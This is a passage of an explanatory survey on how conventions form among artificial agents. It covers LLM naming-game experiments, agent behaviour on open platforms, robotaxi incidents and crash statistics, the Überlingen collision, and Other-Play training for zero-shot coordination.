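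| Llama 2 | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Individual agents had no measurable preference, but groups built on the three Llama models nearly always settled on M. The evidence for Claude is weak, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

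The group preference comes from how the models respond to their histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45% of the time. By the third round, agents chose M about 56% of the time, and each extra M made other agents more likely to see M and choose it too.

Simulations can be much larger if they do not query a model at every meeting. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured the probability of each choice for every possible state of an agent's memory, then let simulated agents draw from those probabilities. They used four models and eleven pairs of words, many of them related to social stereotypes. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six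 or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", single agents behaved nearly the same on all four models, but groups of QwQ-32B or Phi-4 agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his".

Chance mattered less in larger populations. Above a certain size, which varied from two agents to about 10,000, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. By contrast, Mukherjee and colleagues' simulated drivers settled on the left about as often as on the right. Two large populations built on the same language model would therefore probably develop compatible conventions without interacting, while populations built on different models might not.

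### How a minority overturns a name

Committed agents constantly produce the deviations that occur only by chance in Young's model. Suppose everyone in a large population uses M, and each ordinary agent chooses whatever most of its last five partners chose. If 10% of the population then commits to Q, ordinary agents at first remember three or more Qs less than 1% of the time, and the use of Q levels off at about 11%. If 25% commit, about 10% of ordinary agents choose Q, which raises its share to 33%. Then 20% of ordinary agents choose Q, its share rises to 40%, and so on until everyone uses it. Under these assumptions, Q takes over only if more than about 16.5% of the population commits to it.

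Real models are biased toward one of the two letters, which helps explain why the measured thresholds vary so widely. One committed agent in 48 was enough to move a Llama 3 group from Q to M, while moving a Llama 2 group from M to Q took two-thirds of the population. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on Q switched to M with no committed agents. These figures are rough because the groups were small, the Llama 3 test used three runs and a shorter memory, and most of the tests allowed 30 rounds for the change.

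Experiments with human groups found a threshold of about 25%, and Shymanski and colleagues cite estimates of 20–30% from experiments and models. In one run described in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), six committed agents in a group of 24 (25%) replaced the established name within 162 meetings. But the Llama results show that a threshold measured in people or in another model may not hold for a new group of agents.

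### Who meets whom

In all these groups, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. They reused the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had measured.

Most populations still agreed, but usually more slowly. With four neighbours each, agents based on QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long as in an unrestricted population, depending on the pair of words. With 16 neighbours, they took at most 1.8 times as long. Occasionally the network changed which word the agents settled on. Agents based on GPT-4o nearly always chose "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but in populations of 100,000 with four neighbours each, they settled on "he" in every run.

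Restricting contact can also help agents agree. Large populations based on Llama 3.1 never settled on either "young" or "old" when any two agents could meet, but always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. When the program reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, they again failed to agree. Agents apparently need to meet the same few partners repeatedly to build local agreement that can spread. However, populations choosing between "more" and "less" almost never agreed on any network.

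The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends greatly on their position in the network. In the network where agents' numbers of neighbours varied most, the median share needed was 3% when the committed agents had the most neighbours, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest.

### How much agents remember

Memory can slow agreement too. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 games among 16 agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent had three neighbours, remembered its last two, five or ten meetings, and chose from ten letters.

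In networks with short paths between agents, pairs with a memory of two matched 99.6% of the time at the end of the game, compared with 85.2% for pairs with a memory of ten. Old experience apparently kept agents using letters that their neighbours had abandoned. Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents similarly did better when they wiped their memories. In more clustered networks, agents with long memory settled sooner, after about 190 meetings compared with 926 for those with short memory, but they settled on several local conventions instead of one. Agents that linked different parts of a network matched less often than the rest because their neighbours used different letters, a little like drivers who live near a border.

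Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, tested groups of ten agents that chose from ten made-up words. None of the 45 groups whose agents had no memory of their partners agreed by the end. With that memory, all five models tested reached complete agreement at least briefly in every run.

The groups did not always stay in agreement. In a further comparison of 72 settings, groups using Qwen2.5-14B always reached agreement and always lost it later, while groups using the larger Qwen2.5-32B lost it in only three. The smaller model gave too much weight to the latest meeting. When four remembered choices favoured one word and the most recent favoured another, it preferred the most recent 69% of the time, compared with 3% for the larger model. This can explain why a single stray choice upset a group, but not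 why some groups failed to recover, since groups in a separate test of such upsets always recovered.

Saab and Abdallah also produced lasting splits by letting only agents with similar preferences meet. Under this rule, groups built on Qwen2.5-32B never agreed, even briefly, in 126 runs with memory, although they agreed reliably under every other pairing rule. Once two words had each become established among different agents, those agents stopped meeting each other.

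### When the agents run on different models

A mixed group can stay divided even when its members have more contact. In one of Saab and Abdallah's populations, which combined two Qwen models with the smaller models Yi and TinyLlama, runs repeatedly ended with eight agents using one word and two using another, divided by model family. Agents from different families met often but rarely switched words. After seeing a different word from another family, Yi agents adopted it in the next round at most 3% of the time, and the others adopted Yi's word at most 5.7% of the time. Yi agents could coordinate with each other, since groups built only on Yi ended in agreement in 17 of 18 runs.

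Unlike the self-taught drivers, these agents had a record of their partners' choices, but some models responded too weakly to it.

*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found a different outcome in mixed groups from seven model families, where the stronger model's name took over. It attributes this to language models' tendency to repeat the majority name in their memory. Larger models do so more consistently, and a less consistent agent is more likely to adopt the other's name. Both studies suggest that a mixed group's convention depends on how its models respond to disagreement, as well as on how many agents start with each name.

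Many of these results come from models released in 2024 or early 2025. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran a limited check with a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Given a sample of their agents' histories, it made the same choice as Gemini 2.0 Flash 95% of the time. This suggests that the two models choose in a similar way, but it does not show how a whole group of agents built on the newer model would behave.

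### Whether the models already knew the game

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about coordination. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply reproduce published findings. They gave 14 models the rules of the game and asked what it resembled, what to do after a match and how play would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that play would converge on a single choice.

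They also point out that the original program cut an agent's list of words to the last one that matched, which makes later matches more likely. That cannot fully explain the agreement, because Mehdizadeh and Hilbert offered their agents all ten letters every time, and the agents still reduced the number in use, often to one.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original study, report asking the models whether they faced one player or a population. The models always answered one player. Advice to keep repeating a successful choice works with one partner, but in a group it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. The agents did not follow that advice rigidly. In the worked run, for example, D gave up M after a single mismatch, as Llama 3.1 usually does.

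The reply is most convincing about the group preferences. General knowledge of coordination games gives no reason to prefer M to Q, and it cannot explain why a Llama 3.1 population would abandon an agreement on Q that already earned every agent full points. But knowing that matching others earns points could still explain much of why the agents agree at all. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how such agents settle on a particular convention than of whether they could invent the idea of coordinating. Human players also start with that idea. Barrie and Törnberg cite research in which economics students reached the predicted outcomes of coordination games more often than other people.

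A simpler explanation for agreement is that the agents share a default answer. When Flint Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did every group. Agents can then match without interacting, as with cars that share a network. Defaults cannot explain the results for Q and M, where single agents were evenly split, or those of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, whose model chose its first letter almost evenly in 2,000 trials. Defaults may still contribute to unusually fast agreement elsewhere. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* reports that its quickest model agreed 28 times as fast as the classic naming game, which works out to about 74 meetings.

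### Names compared with sides of the road

The agents in these games change their behaviour without any change to their neural networks. Their latest results are in their prompts, so unlike a car with a fixed habit, they can switch names after one or two mismatches. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), agents instead learned names for objects through training, with an average of 100,000 interactions each. The language-model agents that agreed by round 15 had at most a few dozen. The trained agents had a harder task and started with no language, so the difference mainly reflects how much a language model has already learned before the game starts.

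Mistakes are also much less harmful in the naming game. Two agents that choose between two letters at random gain 25 points per meeting on average, because a match gains twice as many points as a mismatch loses. In the two-driver game, random choices lose 2 points on average. An agent can learn a stranger's preferred letter by getting it wrong once, but a driver has to find out which side the other car will take before they meet.

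Copies of one model resemble cars with a shared policy because they have the same tendencies. But the copies have separate memories, so they can start on different letters and influence each other, which makes their agreement more informative than that of identical cars. It is still weak evidence about partners built on another model, as the groups that included Yi show.

### Names on open platforms

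Outside the laboratory, agents usually earn no points for using the same words. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where more than two million registered AI agents could post, comment and vote. The average content of posts soon stabilized, but individual posts remained varied, and the agents kept introducing new phrases and dropping old ones. They adapted very little to the agents they interacted with and did not come to agree on which accounts were influential.

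The Moltbook result shows that frequent contact alone does not make agents alike. It is weaker evidence about conventions, because people who share a language also keep changing what they talk about. The Moltbook agents also had no set of equivalent names to choose from and no penalty for choosing differently from one another.

Usernames offer a closer comparison. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 1,201 names that agents chose for themselves on a wiki. The names contained 4,128 capitalised pieces, such as "Scout" or "Helper", but only 256 of these were distinct. Newcomers used a piece about as often as it appeared in the names they could see. If two in ten recent names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it too.

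When agents copy a habit in proportion to how common it is, the habit spreads without becoming universal. An agent that instead followed the majority of five names drawn from the same population would use "Scout" only 6% of the time when 20% of names contained it, and 94% of the time when 80% did, so nearly all names or almost none would soon contain it. The wiki agents didn't need to agree, since a username works whether or not it resembles the others. Some of the similarity may not come from copying, because the most common pieces included "Open", "AI" and "Agent", which agents of the same kind might well have chosen independently.

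## Robotaxis and the unwritten rules of public streets

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, now encounter local driving customs daily in several American cities, and a car that misjudges one can block a street. Engineers give these cars many of the rules that simulated drivers have to discover, so the cars' failures are weak evidence about whether machines invent conventions. They are better evidence about what happens when a machine has to apply a human rule among strangers. Most of the documented cases involve Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which runs the largest service.

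### Dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. American drivers treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and cars then cross in order of arrival. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars follow the same rule and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) describes other Waymo cars stopping in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service in the city and resumed it on Sunday evening, according to Fortune (2025).

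The company attributes the delays to its remote assistance. When a car's software has low confidence in how to handle a dark traffic signal, it sometimes sends a request for a person to confirm its choice before the car moves. During the power cut, these requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road for a reply.

A fairly small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose the staff can answer 60 requests an hour. If 50 arrive in an hour, few cars wait long. If 80 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 each hour, and after three hours a new request takes an hour to reach the front. Waymo's account includes neither the real rates nor the number of cars that got stuck.

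The four-way-stop rule may also not have helped enough. The Drive quotes a passenger who got out after several minutes and walked, and who thought the many people crossing at the unlit traffic signals had confused the car. Under the rule, cars go in order of arrival, but a car facing an unbroken stream of pedestrians never gets a turn. Human drivers in that position usually creep forward until someone lets them through.

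Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, said in another Fortune report (2025) that driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure. Stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but it makes a traffic jam worse when many cars do it. Waymo responded by sending all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out.

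### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. This is a norm, like stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Drivers who violate it can be fined, and some buses carry cameras to catch them.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then set off too early. The company explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. This design caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as being in its way and drove on to make room.

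The cars detected the bus and began to obey the rule, but a mistaken prediction then made them follow a conflicting rule that the designers had also supplied. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions. According to NHTSA's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), by late November the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined to suspend service. It believed that its updated cars already did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

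The update prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over making way for another vehicle. All 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November, so Waymo had already made the repair when the formal recall came in December. The violations continued, though, and Education Week (2026) put the Austin district's count at 23 in January.

At least one of the later cases had a different cause, which the National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. In San Francisco, the problem had been that help came too late.

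Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo. A car trained only to imitate the traffic around it that morning would have learned to break the rule.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents it identified took place after the software update (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Both statements can be true, and the update may well have fixed the fault it was written for but not others. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

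### Horns in a car park

In the summer of 2024, parked Waymos in San Francisco kept neighbours awake by honking at each other. Waymo had designed its cars to honk, as human drivers do, when another vehicle reverses towards them. heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* reports that this set off chain reactions in a parking lot the company had rented. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that the honking began on 28 July and continued after at least two software updates.

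The cars' sensors were working, and every car followed the same rule of honking when another car reversed towards it. This happens only occasionally on a street but constantly in a crowded car park. Waymo's engineers had apparently not foreseen what would happen when most of the cars nearby were also Waymos. A human attendant moving parked cars at night would know not to honk at a colleague, although no traffic code requires this.

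### Stand-offs between companies

By autumn 2026, Waymo, Amazon's Zoox and Tesla were all running robotaxis in Austin. In October, someone filmed one car from each company stuck on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. In *First Robotaxi Triell*, Herger (2026) points out that robotaxis prepared for human drivers now also meet each other, and that robotaxis are erratic in different ways from people.

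快科技's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes a stand-off between a Tesla Cybercab, a Zoox and a Waymo. The person who filmed it said that the Waymo kept edging forward, while the Cybercab reversed to make room and came forward again several times. The report blames the stand-off on the companies' cars running separate programs that cannot negotiate with each other.

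Of these cases, this one looks most like a clash of incompatible conventions, but the video isn't enough to tell whether it was. A car that insists on going first should be compatible with one that gives way, and the Cybercab did try to give way. It may have had nowhere to back into, or it may have treated each pause by the Waymo as an invitation to go. The account includes no explanation from any of the companies.

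A second stand-off in Austin, in early November, is easier to understand because one car broke a rule that Waymo's and Tesla's cars normally follow. A Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Cybercab, which could not back up because another Waymo had pulled up behind it. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relies on photographs and an account from the Cybercab's passenger. Clearing the deadlock required a car to reverse, the same step at which the simulated drivers in Tartu got stuck.

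Encounters between different companies' robotaxis will probably increase faster than the fleets do. If two companies each double their fleets, the number of possible pairs with one car from each quadruples.

Two driverless cars can collide without failing to coordinate. In Phoenix on 16 November, an oncoming car hit a Waymo at speed and pushed it into the next lane, where it struck another Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Three people went to hospital.

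### When people wait and when they go round

In November 2026, 23 Waymos lined up behind a double-parked vehicle in San Francisco. Herger (2026), in *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos*, concludes from a video that a double solid line kept them from passing it. A year earlier, Ludwick, a Waymo representative, described nearly the same dilemma in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Drivers should neither cross a double yellow line nor obstruct traffic, but a stopped delivery truck can force them to do one or the other. Many human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and briefly cross the line.

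The same month, another Waymo made the opposite mistake. The California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco while officers cleared debris. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car tried to get round the stopped line, edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the car went back to waiting with the other traffic.

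In both places, something was blocking the lane. People know that they may go round a delivery truck but not a police blockade, because they understand why each vehicle has stopped. Making the cars generally more assertive, or more patient, would have corrected one mistake and made the other more likely. Waymo has not explained either mistake in these reports, so the cars may also have misread what was in front of them.

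### Why identical cars fail together

Each Waymo in that queue ran software from the same company and faced much the same scene, so if that software ruled out going round the truck, all 23 cars could wait indefinitely. If 23 human drivers had been waiting instead, each with an independent one-in-five chance of going round, the chance of all of them staying put would have been less than 1%. Once one driver went, others would probably have followed.

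The same applies to rare faults. If 100 cars at dark traffic lights on a given day each have a 5% chance of getting stuck, those chances might be independent, as they roughly are for human drivers. Or all the cars might share a flaw that some unusual condition triggers on 5% of days.

| | Average number stuck | Days with none stuck | Days with more than 15 stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars fail independently | 5 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
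| Cars fail together | 5 | 95% | 5% |

The average is the same, but a city copes much more easily with a few stalled cars every day than with 100 at once. Real fleets fall somewhere between these two cases. Some Waymo cars got stuck at dark traffic signals on the same day that others crossed thousands of them, because each car meets slightly different conditions even when the software is the same.

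Cars in one fleet also depend on the same support. The San Francisco cars shared remote staff, so each request lengthened the wait for others. A hardware limit can have a similar effect. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that in July 2026, Waymos idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. No traffic rule was at issue, but the cars had similar batteries and had sat in the same jam.

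In Young's model, many drivers almost never make the same mistake at once, but a software release can cause a whole fleet to do so. Waymo's August release reached most of its cars in mid-September 2025, and the first known case of a Waymo car stopping for a school bus and then leaving too early was on 22 September. Waymo told NHTSA that all the recalled cars had the defect.

The same uniformity makes repairs fast. Once the school-bus update was ready, Waymo installed it in the whole fleet in 12 days, whereas Sweden spent four years preparing its drivers and roads to switch sides of the road. But an update can fix only a fault that engineers have correctly identified, and a mistake in the update also spreads to every car.

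### Crash rates compared with human drivers

These incidents come from a fleet that crashes much less often than human drivers do. Waymo calculates that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. They had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

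The company chose the method, but an outside study also found that its cars crashed less often than human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps, while people often don't report theirs, so the researchers read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024. The study still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, because no national rule requires companies to report mileage.

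The two calculations differ most in San Francisco and Austin. The IIHS figures by city are from Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

| | Waymo: crashes with injuries, to June 2026 | IIHS: crashes worth reporting, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All cities studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | Slightly more, small sample |

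The columns cover different crashes and years. Waymo also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues compare Waymo's cars with human driving across the whole urban area. Quiet suburbs lower the human rate for the whole area, which could make Waymo's cars in central San Francisco look worse than they are. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt in a crash. This could make them look safer than they are. Neither comparison covers freeways.

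Crash types give some indication of how well the cars fit in with human drivers. Waymo counts 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. Junctions are where drivers most need to agree on who goes first, so the cars evidently do this well in ordinary traffic. Some of the advantage may come from giving way more often than a person would, which takes extra time but does not show up in a crash rate.

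If the cars often braked in ways that surprised people, other drivers would probably rear-end them unusually often. Teoh and colleagues found that the cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers. The cars ran into others 91% less often, so their advantage over human drivers was much larger in the crashes that depend mainly on their own driving.

These figures include a blocked junction or an illegally passed school bus only if someone crashes. Austin's school district documented 23 such passes, but Waymo's figures for the city show no crashes with serious injuries in 21 million miles.

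## Rules fixed in advance and training that avoids arbitrary choices

The companies whose robotaxis got stuck in Austin could agree on a rule for narrow streets before their cars meet. For situations nobody foresees, they could agree on a training method that discourages habits that cars trained separately would not share. Researchers have tried both approaches on problems simpler than city traffic.

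### Traffic laws for robots on a grid

In the early 1990s, computer scientists at Stanford hoped to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots that different people would program. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, looked for a way for such robots to share space without a central controller or negotiation at every step. They proposed social laws, restrictions that every programmer accepts beforehand, such as keeping to the right of a path.

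They worked out several laws for robots that move one square at a time on an *n*-by-*n* grid. Robots that cannot sense each other can all follow the same circuit through every square. This prevents collisions, but on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, a robot may need almost a million steps to reach the square just behind it.

If robots can detect others one square away, the law can allow them more freedom. It turns widely spaced rows and columns into one-way streets, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. The first robot to reach a crossing goes first, and if two arrive together, the one travelling along a column goes first. In the blocks between the streets, robots follow a set path that includes a compulsory wait.

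Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that simpler rules borrowed from human traffic, such as giving way to the right, quickly lead to deadlocks. If four robots reach a crossing from four directions at once, each has another on its right, so they all wait. With one-way streets, robots can arrive from only two directions, so one tie-breaking rule is enough.

They proved that robots under this law never collide. They also proved that a trip of *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n* steps, provided that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of *n*. The extra 2*n* comes from the compulsory wait, so it weighs most heavily on short trips. These are the limits for a grid with 1,000 rows, leaving out smaller terms:

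| Steps on an empty grid | Steps under the law, at most | Times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,100 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

The wait is meant to limit how often robots stop and start. It adds time but uses hardly any energy, because a waiting robot can switch itself off. If the first move after a stop takes only 1.5 times as long as any other move, the designers can drop the wait, and trips take about 1.5 times as long as on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggest that good acceleration might therefore be more valuable than a sophisticated communication scheme.

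All of this assumes that every robot obeys. Designers also have to find a suitable law. Shoham and Tennenholtz devised theirs by hand, and they proved that finding a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, so no known method is efficient in every case.

### Opposite manoeuvres in the air

Airliners use a fixed rule of this kind when they come too close to each other. Their traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The aircraft have to take different roles, like two cars at a one-lane bridge.

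Each computer tracks the other aircraft through its transponder, a radio that replies with its altitude, and calculates whether climbing or descending would leave more space between them. The first to choose sends its choice to the other, which must take the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same time, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. No two aircraft have the same address, so this rule always breaks the tie, however similar their situations are.

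This instruction to the crew is called a resolution advisory. FlightGlobal reports that, according to the German accident investigators, the system's design requires crews to follow an advisory even against a controller's instructions. In 2002, not every pilot worked under that rule.

### Two rules over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. They collided above the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people aboard died, 69 of them on the Tupolev (FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 60 passengers and nine crew). Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and the controller's tapes:

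| Seconds after the controller's first call | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | Flies level |
| About 7 | TCAS advises a climb, but the crew continues to descend | TCAS advises a descent and the crew descends |
| About 14 | The controller repeats the instruction | Continues to descend |
| About 35 | TCAS advises a steeper climb | Continues to descend |
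| About 43 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. In the cockpit timeline in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, one crew member points out, "It says 'climb'," and another answers, "He is guiding us down."

Either rule would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. TCAS would have sent the Tupolev up and the Boeing down. The controller's instruction would have sent the Tupolev down while the Boeing, not told to change height, stayed level.

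| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | They separate | They separate |
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | They stay on a collision course | They separate |

Obeying TCAS first and obeying the controller first were thus incompatible conventions, and neither crew could see which one the other was following. The regulations had allowed both. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a text for pilots, explains that American rules clearly put TCAS first, while those of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) did not address the conflict. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators called ICAO's rules ambiguous and found that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently.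 The investigators also criticised the Swiss air traffic control company for inadequate controller training and safety management.

There had been a warning. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people aboard nearly collided in almost the same circumstances.

After Überlingen, ICAO changed its procedures to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise. Like Waymo's update for school buses, the change settled which of two existing rules comes first and added no new manoeuvre.

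### A lever worth less than the others

A rule like this has to cover the situation in advance, and every pilot has to know it. Hu and colleagues, whose Hanabi agents failed with unfamiliar partners, asked what designers should agree on if they know their agents will meet but don't know what problem the agents will face. Their answer is a training method called Other-Play.

"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination illustrates the problem with arbitrary choices using a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Nine levers pay 1 if both players pull the same one, the tenth pays 0.9 if both pull it, and a mismatch pays nothing. Self-play leads a pair to one of the nine, which pay more. But each training run picks its lever arbitrarily, so agents from two runs match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever.

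Other-Play makes the tenth lever the better choice during training too. It relies on relabellings, ways of renaming the parts of a game that leave the game itself unchanged. Here, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers qualifies. In every training episode, the method applies a random relabelling to one of the partners:

Other-Play objective = average over φ of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂))

*J* is the two players' expected joint reward, π₁ and π₂ are their policies, and φ is the relabelling. If both policies always pull the third lever, for example, the shuffle makes the partner's choice random among the nine, and the average reward is 0.11. The shuffle never moves the tenth lever, so two policies that always pull it earn 0.9 every time. Agents that pull the tenth lever half the time and one of the others half the time would average only about 0.25. The tenth lever would still be the best choice if it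 paid only 0.12.

Other-Play needs no examples of how the stranger behaves, unlike Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, which learns a convention from observations. However, Other-Play assumes that the stranger's designers also used it.

### Shuffled colours in Hanabi

In Hanabi, renaming the five colours does not change the game, so Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours separately for each player during training. An agent then cannot learn that a hint about blue means "discard your first card", because its partner may see the same card as red. They added the shuffling to two versions of a self-play method, one of which also trained agents to predict which of their own cards they could safely play or discard.

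| Training | Score with itself | Score with other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered self-play scores and raised cross-play scores in both versions. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, perhaps because it leads agents to act on what they know about the cards rather than on private codes.

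The members of a board-game club averaged 15.75 with the best Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. Each pair of games used the same deck with two different people, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. Twenty people is a small sample, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

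Shuffling the colours did not remove every private code. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Swapping colours does not change that code, because it treats all colours alike, but a new partner would have no reason to guess it.

### Two equally good plans

Treutlein and colleagues found a deeper problem in a game with only two levers and two rounds. Partners gain 1 if they choose the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's first choice before making the second. In the first round, they can only guess. If they happen to match, they can use that as a precedent in two ways, by both repeating their choice or by both switching.

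If both partners follow the same plan, they earn an average of 0.5 over the two rounds. Half the time they match in the first round and are then certain to gain 1 in the second. Otherwise they toss coins again. But if one partner repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a mismatch in the second, and they average −0.5. Other-Play rates the two plans equally, and separate training runs produced both.

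Treutlein and colleagues solved this by having each designer train several agents, score them with a neural network of fixed random numbers that all designers share, and keep the highest scorer. Agents chosen this way matched almost as well as possible. However, sharing that network is an arbitrary agreement made in advance, and designers who can share it could instead agree to keep right. Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version of the problem, in which designers may share general ideas but not code, settings or random numbers. A general preference for simple plans might still lead everyone to repeat a successful choice.

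Other-Play also requires knowing which relabellings leave the game unchanged. These are easy to find for the colours in Hanabi, but Cui, Hu and colleagues point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) that finding them is computationally hard in general. Their agents got competitive results without this knowledge by learning in levels, each responding to the level below. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) keeps the idea of Other-Play but learns the transformations, including some that do more than relabel.

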